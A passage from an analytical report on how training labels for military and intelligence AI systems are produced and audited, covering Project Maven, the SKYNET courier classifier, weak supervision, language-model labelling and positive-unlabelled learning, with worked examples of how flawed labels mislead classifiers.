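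Developers can also build a judgement about military status into an object class. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which operators no longer controlled the drones. Developers had trained the drones to find fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing three. The label "fuel canister" may have been accurate, but someone had already made the doubtful decision to treat every fuel canister as a military target.

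Location can also be the basis for labeling something hostile. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the Bloomberg reporter Manson describes an argument that US officials made to her about a war in the Pacific. Once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, the military could treat anything still there as hostile, so an algorithm would only need to detect that something is there. The military would then also treat a fishing boat as hostile if its crew never got the warning to leave.

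### Project Maven's first labels

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. For years, reporters have been unable to use freedom-of-information requests to learn about it, and much of what outsiders know comes from the hundreds of interviews behind Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026). More is known about how some early labels were made, because The Intercept obtained emails about it.

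In October 2017 Google, then a Maven contractor, sent overhead images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a company that distributes small tasks to people online. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects. Over the next month engineers improved the guidelines. An account executive at the company confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military.

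A worker who believes the job is about maps has no reason to apply a rule about how insurgents park, which is an advantage for the labels. But that worker also can't tell which mistakes are serious, or notice when an instruction makes no sense for the place in the picture. It is unknown whether this ignorance harmed Maven's labels, because neither the guidelines nor any measurements of agreement are public.

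Some of the early models started out on civilian pictures. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, Manson told NPR that they could recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, a bridal veil and a groom's suit before the team repurposed them for war. On drone footage they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, and labelled a cloud as a school bus. Operators noticed the errors and stopped using the models. They could spot these errors by looking at the footage, but if the software had called a farmer a "combatant", nothing on the screen would have shown them that the label was wrong.

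The team took its algorithms to Somalia in December 2017. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says they chose it because someone on the team knew a commander there and a failure would upset few people. The software assessed every frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off. At 30 frames a second, even a detector that finds an object in 95% of frames misses it 1.5 times a second on average. The software also marked far more objects than the analysts wanted to see. The analysts soon disconnected it, and the project sent someone experienced in watching drone video to win them back.

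That person also worked on the shape of the mark. A box leaves the figure inside it visible, but a solid blob can cover whatever is on the figure's shoulder, which might be a weapon the operator needs to see to check the software. If developers later reused the operator's approval as a label, that label would come from a check made without this evidence. An auditor should therefore look at the screen the operators used, since the stored video won't show what the mark covered.

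Maven later had some successes in Somalia. During a live raid, an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. But Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. Taken literally, that is a precision below 50%, which doesn't measure how many people the software missed. The book also gives a "detection accuracy" under 30% in new terrain and sometimes under 10%, but this is harder to interpret without a definition of accuracy. Neither figure measures how often a correctly detected person was a fighter.

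### Barisha, 26 October 2019

On the night US special forces raided the hideout of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, helicopters attacked a van on a nearby road. They killed the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and maimed their friend Barakat Barakat, who said the cousins were driving him home from work at an olive press. The role of the Maven software became public only seven years later. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts from Manson's book that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack.

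On this account, the software correctly labelled the vehicle, and people judged it to be a threat. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, explained their reasoning in NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). He said a normal reaction to warning shots from a helicopter at night would be to stop and turn around, but the van accelerated towards the helicopter. After the first hit, the men ran towards the compound without raising their hands, which the troops also took as hostile intent.

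Written in the same form as the Uruzgan cues, the rule would be that *of drivers near a night raid here who keep going after warning shots, a share p are attacking*. Nobody has offered a value for p. Retired Major General Dana Pittard defended the troops' decision but told NPR that a driver who sees a shot in the dark might well accelerate. Urban added that the men would not have seemed threatening if they had run away from the compound. But Thomas Gregory, a researcher who reviewed hundreds of incident reports from Iraq, pointed out that soldiers elsewhere had shot at people for running away, taking them for escaping fighters.

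The cue was also doubtful. The military's 2020 assessment, which NPR obtained through a lawsuit and reported in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), put the warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van. NPR calculated that at only 15 miles an hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react. A pilot had also reported secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, but the military could not establish what the explosions were.

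The military nevertheless classified the men as "enemy combatants". The analyst who summarised the case had recommended writing a short classified annex with the intelligence behind that status, if any existed. Central Command later found no record that anyone had written the annex. Investigators also did not speak to Barakat. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* adds that they discounted photographs partly because the files lacked metadata, the embedded record of time and place that many messaging services remove. The Pentagon later opened a second review but never released the results.

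No public evidence shows that anyone used the Barisha footage for training. If someone did, an auditor could check the label "vehicle" against photographs of the wreck. The label "combatant" would have an official finding behind it, but it would still rest on what the driver did in two or three seconds. An auditor who finds a status label marked "confirmed by investigation" therefore needs to read the investigation to see what evidence it relied on.

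### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Does better detection save civilians? Shabibi's analysis, published in November 2026 by The Intercept and by the monitoring group Airwars, which titled its version *Maven's dawn*, compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after the software arrived. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays these figures, from which the last row follows:

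| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Most of the increase in deaths therefore accompanied the increase in strikes. Finding more targets was one of Maven's aims, but the military had other reasons to strike more often. President Trump had declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted a requirement that the military be nearly certain the target was present and no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and contractors played a larger role.

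The Intercept (2019) dates the decision to loosen the strike rules in Somalia to March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore includes strikes under both the strict and the loose rules. Starting the comparison in March 2017 would be fairer, though it would leave fewer strikes to compare. The "after" period is also flawed because it includes the time when the analysts had disconnected the software. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. His figures give no evidence that Maven made strikes safer, but they can't establish that it made them more dangerous.

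Official casualty records would not settle the question, because they depend on the disputed status labels. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia (The Intercept, 2020). In a case from the 2019 article, the military had classed one of the dead as a terrorist, although that person was apparently not even "associated with al Shabaab", the insurgent group the military was fighting.

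Palantir, whose Maven Smart System displays Maven's detections alongside other intelligence, told Shabibi that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. Members of the Maven team had cited specific cases elsewhere. One wrote that the ten Afghans killed in the Kabul strike of August 2021 would be alive if resistance at Google had not delayed the project. Another, who witnessed a friendly-fire killing in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

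There is evidence for part of this. Manson told NPR that US forces called off a strike because a farmer was crossing the field. The AI had spotted him very quickly, while the humans took about 40 seconds. In Kabul, a good detector might have drawn attention to the child who appeared on the video two minutes before the launch, but it would not have shown that the containers held water. At Uruzgan, the screeners had already detected children, but the drone crew argued until the word was dropped. Detection helps when people have failed to see someone, but it can lead to deaths when it draws attention to a harmless van that people then misjudge.

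### Acted violence

Researchers labelling hostile behaviour rarely have aerial footage of real attacks, so they ask volunteers to act them out. For *Eye in the Sky* (2018), Singh, Patil and Omkar filmed 25 young volunteers from a small drone hovering two to eight metres up. Some pretended to punch, kick, stab, shoot or strangle each other. The dataset has 2,000 images, with 14 points marked on each body, such as the head, elbows and knees. Software estimates where these points are in a new image, measures the angles between the limbs, and classifies the person as violent or not.

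The researchers told each volunteer what to act out, so they knew that the label "stabbing" matched the performance, which analysts of real footage cannot know in the same way. But because the attacks were staged, the classifier learned how 25 people imagine a stabbing should look. Real attackers may hide the knife, and real victims fall differently from friends who know it is a game. The angles also don't show why an arm is raised. A man hammering in a tent peg or dragging an injured friend to safety may come close to one of the violent poses.

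The system was about 94% accurate with one violent person in the picture, and less accurate as the number of violent people rose. But nearly half the people in the dataset were acting violently. If a classifier caught 94% of violent people and wrongly flagged 6% of peaceful ones, only about 1.5% of its flags would be right in a crowd with one attacker per thousand people. To find the system's real false positive rate, someone would have to run it on many hours of footage of ordinary crowds, including sports matches and dancing. Camera height also matters, because a pose filmed from eight metres can shrink to a few pixels when seen from a military drone.

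### What a warm shape can be

A thermal camera records heat radiation, and analysts usually display warmer surfaces as brighter. A person stands out against cool ground at night but may look darker than sun-heated rock, and in between the two can be hard to tell apart. A model trained on images from one season and place therefore learns what a person looks like against that ground.

The list of classes also limits how annotators can label a warm shape. Suo, Wang and colleagues (2023) recorded the public dataset *HIT-UAV* from 60 to 130 metres above schools, car parks, roads and playgrounds, by day and by night. Its 2,898 images have boxes for people, cars, bicycles and other vehicles. A fifth class, "DontCare", is for objects the annotators could not assign to the other four, which is good practice because it spares them from guessing. But there is no class for animals, so training on this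 dataset does not teach a detector to tell a person from a goat or any other animal.

*BIRDSAI* (Bondi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses footage of elephants, lions, giraffes and people that conservationists filmed at night in southern Africa as part of an effort against poaching. The annotators labeled the people "human", although the system's users would be looking for poachers. A ranger who sees a human infers a poacher from the rule that nobody else should be in the park at that hour, and can test the rule by stopping the person. If the annotators had written "poacher" instead, they would also have labeled any lost tourists or other rangers as poachers in the training data.

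Neither dataset supports the Uruzgan crew's interpretation of a cold spot on a man's chest. To train a detector of concealed weapons, researchers would have to film people with and without hidden weapons, in various clothes and weather, and record what each person carried.

Newer datasets have mainly improved the object labels. *Visible-Thermal Tiny Object Detection* (Ying, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) pairs thermal video with ordinary video of the same scenes, in about 93,000 frames with 1.2 million boxes. Annotators can therefore check a warm shape against the visible image. More than 81% of the objects are smaller than 16 by 16 pixels. At that size, a slight error in a box's position sharply lowers its intersection over union, so the paper also proposes a measure that is less sensitive to small errors. The seven classes are all objects, such as cars, ships and pedestrians. A larger dataset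 of this kind can make a detector much better at finding pedestrians, but it adds no information about what they intend.

### When the terrain or the camera changes

Correct labels can still produce a bad classifier if the images it is used on differ from those it was trained on. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program that recognised missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the developers first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slant. When they switched to a sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above, the program was right about 25% of the time.

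The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence, and Military Times also reports it as a self-rating, so the figure doesn't show that measured accuracy fell from 90%. A program's confidence may stay high when the patterns in its training data no longer apply. To check it, an evaluator counts how many of the new cases scored at around 90% are right. The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the published account can't show which change made the program perform worse. An auditor would want to change them one at a time.

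Maven's developers had the same problem in Ukraine in 2022, where their models were at first unprepared for snow or tanks. Manson describes how they rushed to collect satellite images and retrained the algorithms overnight, after which the algorithms began to find Russian armour. Retraining worked because people could recognise a tank in the new images and label it. Annotators could not tell from more footage of a new country which villagers were fighters, and they might carry over a rule from the last war.

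### The school at Minab

Labels can also become outdated. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American missile strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12. The building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall was built between the school and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016.

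The US target records still classified the building as a naval facility, which it no longer was. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, and the correction never reached the people choosing targets.

These findings come from reporting, because the Pentagon had not published its investigation when lawmakers demanded it in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review who blamed outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI (relayed in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). None of these accounts describes a classifier mistaking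 a school for a base in a picture.

Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent target information, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays American reporting. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Before relying on such a check, an auditor can test it by planting a few entries known to be out of date and seeing whether the system flags them. Every label on a place also needs the date someone entered it and the date of the newest evidence that supports it.

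## Checking labels produced by search terms and filters

Most of the labels examined so far came from people looking at pictures, but a developer who needs thousands of labels quickly can write a search query and treat whatever it returns as examples of what they are looking for. The clearest public record of this practice comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In May 2015 The Intercept published two sets of NSA slides, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, about SKYNET, a program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda's couriers.

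### From a courier's route to a search query

One set of slides, reproduced in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), contains the rules of thumb. One slide maps a courier's weekly path "as described by the targets", and the next turns the path into database searches for people who have travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and for people who go to Peshawar every other Sunday. Analysts were to look among these travellers for people who often swapped handsets or switched their phones off, or who were one or two contacts away from a number already under surveillance. Another slide adds people who only receive calls. All of these cues have innocent explanations. For example, traders travel between the same cities, and people short of money may wait for others to call them.

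The other set, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes an attempt to train a classifier. The team scanned about 55 million "selectors" (here, phone identifiers), all seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and measured 80 features of their calls, contacts and travel. Its positive examples were seven pairs of phone number and SIM identity belonging to known couriers. Journalists usually describe these as seven terrorists, but one person who changed SIM cards could account for two pairs. For negative examples, the team drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that none belonged to a target.

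### How the labels became circular

Seven positives are very few, so the team went looking for more:

1. It searched an archive of intelligence reports for those containing both "S2I11", the designation of an NSA office, and the word "courier".
2. It took the phone numbers from those reports and removed any that weren't mobile.
3. It kept the numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns in a tracking tool called SmartTracker.
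4. It added them to the training data alongside the known couriers.

The first step can pick up people who aren't couriers, because a report about a courier may also mention his brother's number or that of someone an analyst has ruled out. The third step makes the labels circular. Suppose the search returns 200 numbers, 40 of which belong to couriers, and 30 of the couriers and 30 of the other people travel in ways an analyst finds interesting. The filter keeps only those 60 numbers, so everyone labeled "courier" travels in these ways, though only half are couriers. A classifier that measures travel will therefore learn that such travel strongly predicts the label, however weakly it predicts who is a courier. Training also can't teach the classifier to find people like the ten couriers the filter removed, because they are no longer among the positive examples.

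In this example the filter raised the share of couriers from 20% to 50%, so it would be a reasonable way to choose whom to investigate next. It does harm only when its output is used as a label, because analysts can then no longer use the data to test whether travel distinguishes couriers from other people.

The filter and the use of travel among the features are both documented. We can only infer how heavily the final classifier relied on travel, because the slides don't list the 80 features and the best version used a subset called "outgoing". According to the closing slide, the features found selectors with "courier-like" travel patterns, which suggests that the classifier did rely on travel. An auditor with access to the system could retrain it without the features the filter used and measure how much its performance drops.

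### What the results measured

The agency compared a classifier trained on the seven pairs with one trained on the enlarged set. The second and third rows below follow from the first:

| | Seven known pairs | With numbers from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate when missing half the couriers | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| False alarms among 100,000 people | 180 | 8 |
| False alarms among 55 million people | 99,000 | 4,400 |
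| Mean reciprocal rank | 1/9.9 | 1/14 |
| Numbers already under surveillance in the top 500 | 5 | 21 |
| Numbers already under surveillance in the top 100 | 1 | 6 |

The false alarm rate is the same as the false positive rate. If 100 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers, the better classifier would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 other people, a precision of about 1%. The earlier classifier would have a precision of about 0.05%.

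Mean reciprocal rank got worse. An evaluator usually calculates it by ranking each held-out courier against the test population, dividing 1 by each rank, and averaging the results. It depends mainly on the best-ranked couriers, while the false alarm rate in the table depends on the middle one of the seven. Suppose the first classifier ranked four of the couriers 2nd, 5th, 170th and 181st, and the other three far down. Its mean reciprocal rank would be about 1/10, and 180 people would rank above the middle courier. If the second classifier ranked four of them 7th, 8th, 8th and 9th, and the other three far down, it would score about 1/14, but only eight people would rank above the middle courier. The second classifier is better for an agency that can investigate hundreds of numbers, but an agency that can investigate only five would do better with the first.

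The false alarm rate also depends on which innocent people the couriers are compared with. In an earlier test, a simpler classifier had error rates of 10–20%, but it did much worse when the team compared the couriers only with selectors that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left the region. Even in that group, most people presumably didn't travel the couriers' route. A classifier that had learned only to spot frequent travellers could distinguish the couriers from them, but would wrongly flag lorry drivers, traders and reporters who use the same roads.

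The last two rows count "tasked" selectors, which are numbers the agency already had under surveillance. A random hundred would contain 0.13 of them on average, so six is 46 times better than chance. The team took the 21 in the top 500 as a sign that it was "on the right track". But this count measures agreement with earlier analysts, who may have used the same travel rules to choose whom to watch. Finding a courier nobody had noticed would not raise it. The count may also include training examples, because the slides describe no step that removed them from the ranking, and numbers taken from intelligence reports are likely to be under surveillance already.

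"Tasked" means that a selector was under surveillance, not that its user was a courier. If the 0.13% share from random selection held for all 55 million selectors, about 70,000 were tasked, far more than any plausible number of al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept (2015) reported that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

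### The journalist in the results

One slide shows the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, and identifies its holder as "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN", where "PROB" appears to mean "probably". Ahmad Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide notes his employer but also labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) overstates his ranking by giving him the highest courier probability of all. The slide compares him only with others who had travelled to those two cities.

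Zaidan's work required him to visit the places and meet the people that a courier would. The label "al-Qaeda" probably didn't come from the classifier, because the slide also shows a watch-list number, which suggests that the government already had a file on him. The presentation contains no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it. If his phone number was already under surveillance, his high rank would also have counted as a success in the tasked-selector score.

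### The testing, and whether anyone died because of it

Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the tests in a 2016 interview with Ars Technica. He said there were very few known terrorists to work with, and that the results would be worthless if the agency had trained and tested on the same records. According to the slides, the team held out each of the seven pairs in turn and trained on the other six, which partly addresses his criticism. But if two pairs belonged to one person, the classifier was still tested on someone whose habits were in its training data. It is also unclear from the slides whether the random selectors used in testing were different from those used in training. If they were the same, the reported false alarm rates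 are too low.

The small number of couriers is the more serious problem. Even if the seven were a random sample of couriers, finding four of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. Ball told SC Magazine that the agency's algorithm, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), was good, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative.

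No public document connects a strike to a SKYNET score, although some headlines suggested that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that officials relied on such a program alone to choose targets, and more likely that they used its results as one source among several. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but phone metadata has many uses besides this classifier. Journalists who believed the United States was targeting them later sued.

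The agency planned for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports. That reviewer would catch some errors, such as a phone attributed to the wrong person, but probably not a mistaken belief the whole team shared about how couriers travel.

### Letting many rules vote

SKYNET's filter was a labelling function, although the term came later. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) set out a general method for using such rules, now usually called weak supervision. Developers write several labelling functions, each of which labels a case "yes" or "no" or leaves it unlabelled. Software estimates how reliable each function is and combines their labels into a probability for each case. The developers then train a classifier on those probabilities.

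The basic version describes each rule by two numbers: β, how often it gives an answer, and α, how often its answers are right. If the rules make their mistakes independently, the probability of a particular set of votes together with a particular truth is

½ × (one factor for each rule)

Each rule votes with probability β, and when it votes, it is correct with probability α. Its factor in the probability of the observed votes is therefore βα if its vote matches the true label, β(1 − α) if its vote contradicts the true label, and 1 − β if it gives no answer. The true label is unknown, so the software adds the probabilities for "yes" and "no" and looks for the values of α and β that make the observed votes most likely.

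It may seem surprising that this can work without a single correct answer to compare with. But two independent rules agree either when both are right or when both are wrong, so

agreement = α₁α₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

Two rules that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases, while two coin tosses agree on 50%. With three rules that always answer, there are three rates of agreement and three unknown accuracies. Writing a₁₂ for twice the agreement between rules 1 and 2, minus 1, the solution is

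(2α₁ − 1)² = a₁₂ × a₁₃ ÷ a₂₃

provided the rules do better than chance on the whole.

The ½ at the front of the first formula is the base rate, the assumed share of cases that are positive. If two independent rules, each 90% accurate, both label a selector "courier", the formula gives a 98.8% probability that the label is correct. If only one selector in 10,000 belongs to a courier, the correct probability is 0.8%. An auditor should therefore ask what base rate the developers entered.

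The method has worked well where its results could be checked. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built *Snorkel*, a widely used tool for it, and worked with users in medicine, industry and defence. Across two government medical projects and four public datasets, the resulting classifiers performed on average within 3.6% of those trained on large hand-labelled collections. They could also classify cases that the rules missed. For example, none of the 33 labelling functions labelled a sentence describing a disease that appeared after a patient received magnesium, but the trained network correctly classified the sentence as linking the two. These comparisons required hand-labelled test cases, and SKYNET's team had seven such cases.

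### When two rules share one source

Suppose an agency uses three rules to label phone numbers:

- Rule A votes "courier" if the number appears in a report containing that word.
- Rule B votes "courier" if the number is on a watch list.
- Rule C votes "courier" if a captured address book links the number to courier work.

Otherwise, each rule votes "not a courier". A and B are each right 60% of the time, and C is right 90% of the time. Clerks take nearly all the watch list's entries from the reports that A searches, so A and B agree on 98% of numbers. If the two rules were independent, they would agree on 52%.

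| Rule | True accuracy | Estimate if A and B are independent | Estimate if they share a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, report search | 60% | 60% | 99% |
| B, watch list | 60% | 60% | 99% |
| C, address book | 90% | 90% | 58% |

The software takes the high agreement between A and B as a sign that both are accurate. Rule C disagrees with both of them on 42% of numbers, so the software treats it as inaccurate. When A and B agree, the software gives their label a combined probability above 99.9%, even if C disagrees, yet about 40% of those labels are wrong. The method labels 61% of numbers correctly, whereas the agency would have got 90% right with C alone.

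The auditor can't detect the mistake from these votes, because some set of three accuracies will always fit the three rates of agreement here. The auditor has to find out where each rule gets its information, in this case by asking the watch-list clerks what they copy from.

With more rules, software can look for pairs that agree more often than their accuracies would explain. Ratner and Bach's team needed this check because users often wrote near-duplicate rules. In their extreme example, five of ten rules always vote alike and are right half the time, while the other five vote independently and are right 99% of the time. The basic formula rates the first five as 100% accurate and the other five as 50% accurate. In *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017), copies of a purely random rule could outvote the real rules until the software estimated which rules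 were connected.

This correction can also cause errors. *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021) notes that developers often ignore such connections, but also finds that adding plausible connections that don't exist can cause substantial errors. Developers can at least measure how much their rules overlap. *SALUS* (2026), a system that looks for wrong answers in database benchmarks, uses rules based on different kinds of evidence. Rules of different kinds had an average correlation of only 0.081, and the developers checked the results on 298 hand-verified tasks.

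Developers then often keep only the cases with a high combined probability and treat those labels as certain, a practice described in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025). This can hide a bad estimate. In the example, nearly every label that rests on A and B would pass the cutoff. The final dataset would contain the word "courier" but not the votes behind it, so an auditor also needs the original table of votes.

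### When a prompt becomes the rule

Developers increasingly use large language models to label data. They write an instruction, such as "mark this message as courier activity if the sender arranges suspicious travel", and the model applies it to every message. The prompt is then the rule of thumb. Unlike an analyst's habits, it is written down, so an auditor can read it. But "suspicious" is as vague as "interesting" was in the SKYNET filter, and the model fills in the definition from its training. The full rule is therefore the prompt plus the specific model version, and changing either can change the labels.

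*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) reports the test closest to security work. The researchers had small language models sort reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, then compared the answers with those of ACLED, a project whose staff record political violence worldwide. Four general-purpose models matched ACLED's label on 62–79% of events. Their mistakes were systematic. Google's Gemma 3 4B labelled up to 18% of battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite error. Adding phrases that made an actor sound less legitimate changed up to 67% of labels in Cameroon and 34% in Nigeria.

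Two models that the researchers fine-tuned on 81,104 ACLED records scored 94–97% and hardly reacted to such phrases, but they still treated state forces differently from other armed groups in identical tactical situations. Their scores also measure agreement with ACLED's coders, whose labels the researchers used for both training and testing.

A more detailed prompt helps, but doesn't guarantee that the model follows it. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used a scheme in which announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, staging one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. It measured performance with macro-F1, a score that reflects both false alarms and misses, averaged over all categories, with a maximum of 1. Four small models averaged 0.457 when given only the category names and 0.633 when given definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases.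 An older system with a hand-written decision tree reached 0.824. Reversing the order of the entries in the detailed prompt changed 21% of the labels, even though the definitions stayed the same.

Other tasks are less sensitive to how the prompt is written. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites an experiment in which 100 very different wordings, including one in Shakespearean prose, barely affected a model's ratings. An auditor can test how sensitive a system is by rerunning a few hundred cases with the prompt reworded and its entries reordered.

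Error rates vary widely with the question. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) used a model to label how a patient's condition had changed between scans and found errors in 77 to 103 of 1,975 sentences, or about 4–5%, though some of these were mistakes in the human labels. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), where people checked 100 items by hand, the model was right 97% of the time on a plain descriptive field and 60% of the time on one that required finer distinctions. Most of the errors occurred where the information was implicit. Status labels such as "courier" also usually have to be inferred from the text.

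Repeating the same prompt is not a useful check on accuracy. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a model gave the same answer in 99% of cases over five runs, which shows only that it applied its rule consistently. A prompt change that had worked on a small sample failed on the full dataset.

Even modest labelling errors can lead to false conclusions about groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, producing 13 million labels that were used to test 2,361 hypotheses. The labels led to the wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and half with the smallest. These figures measure how often an analyst would get the wrong answer to a question such as whether one group posts more threats than another, not how often individual labels were wrong. Using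 100 human labels and no model labels cut false findings to about 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without correction. Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk of a wrong conclusion.

Most of these figures come from small or older models. Today's best models probably make fewer mistakes when the text contains the answer, but no model can tell from a travel record why someone went to Lahore.

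### Several models, one mistake

Some developers ask several language models and keep the majority answer, treating each model as a labelling function. The models may be like rules A and B. Companies train them on overlapping text, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if both are accurate overall. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

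*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote count could not be used to identify which one. An auditor who reads that "five models agreed" on a label should therefore ask for a sample that people checked against evidence the models had not seen.

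## Checking labels that start from a list of known suspects

SKYNET's developers had seven confirmed examples of couriers and no confirmed examples of anyone else. Other agencies can easily end up with similar data, because analysts keep files on people they suspect and have little reason to keep files on people they have cleared. Researchers call training a classifier on such data positive-unlabelled learning. The classifier learns from a list of known members of a group (the positives) and a much larger number of people whose status nobody has established (the unlabelled), and has to find the remaining members among the unlabelled.

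### The standard correction

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start with an ordinary classifier that learns to tell listed people from everyone else. Its score for a person with features x estimates the chance that such a person is on the list. That is too low as an estimate of membership, since many members are not on the list. If c is the share of members whom the analysts have listed, then

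P(on list given x) = P(member given x) × c

and dividing by c gives the number the agency wants:

P(member given x) = P(on list given x) ÷ c

The formula is valid only if everyone on the list is really a member and every member had the same chance of being listed, whatever their features.

When the assumptions hold, the method works well. In an artificial dataset where a random fifth of the positives had labels, Elkan and Noto estimated c at 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2. They also tested the method on a protein database in which earlier researchers had found, by hand, 348 positives among 4,906 unlabelled records. To run an equivalent test, an intelligence agency would have to find out the truth about thousands of people it has never investigated.

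*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) calls the random-sample assumption "usually not realistic in practice". *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives the example of a shop that identifies satisfied customers from their ratings and so hears mostly from its most active users. Analysts also find some members of a group more easily than others, and which ones they find can depend on the rule of thumb they use.

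### A correct list that teaches the wrong lesson

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 500 belong to an armed group. Analysts believe that members change phones often to avoid surveillance. In the town, 1,050 people change phones often, and 100 of them are members. Changing phones often is a real but weak sign of membership, since 9.5% of the people who do it are members, compared with 4.5% of everyone else.

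The analysts investigate only phone changers and confirm 50 members, who become the seed list. Every name on it is correct. The table compares this list with one of 50 members drawn at random.

| | 1,050 phone changers | 8,950 other people |
|---|---|---|
| Actual members | 100 (9.5%) | 400 (4.5%) |
| Names on a random list, on average | 10 | 40 |
| Estimated chance of membership from the random list | 9.5% | 4.5% |
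| Names on the analysts' list | 50 | 0 |
| Estimated chance from the analysts' list, using the true c of 0.1 | 47.6% | 0% |
| Estimated chance from the analysts' list, when the software also estimates c | 100% | 0% |

With the true value of c, the formula gives the right total of 500 members but places all of them among the phone changers. Developers rarely know c and have to estimate it. Elkan and Noto recommend using the average of the classifier's scores for listed people. Here every listed person has the same score, 50 ÷ 1,050, so the estimate of c is also 50 ÷ 1,050. Dividing each phone changer's score by that estimate gives 1, so the software reports every phone changer as a certain member.

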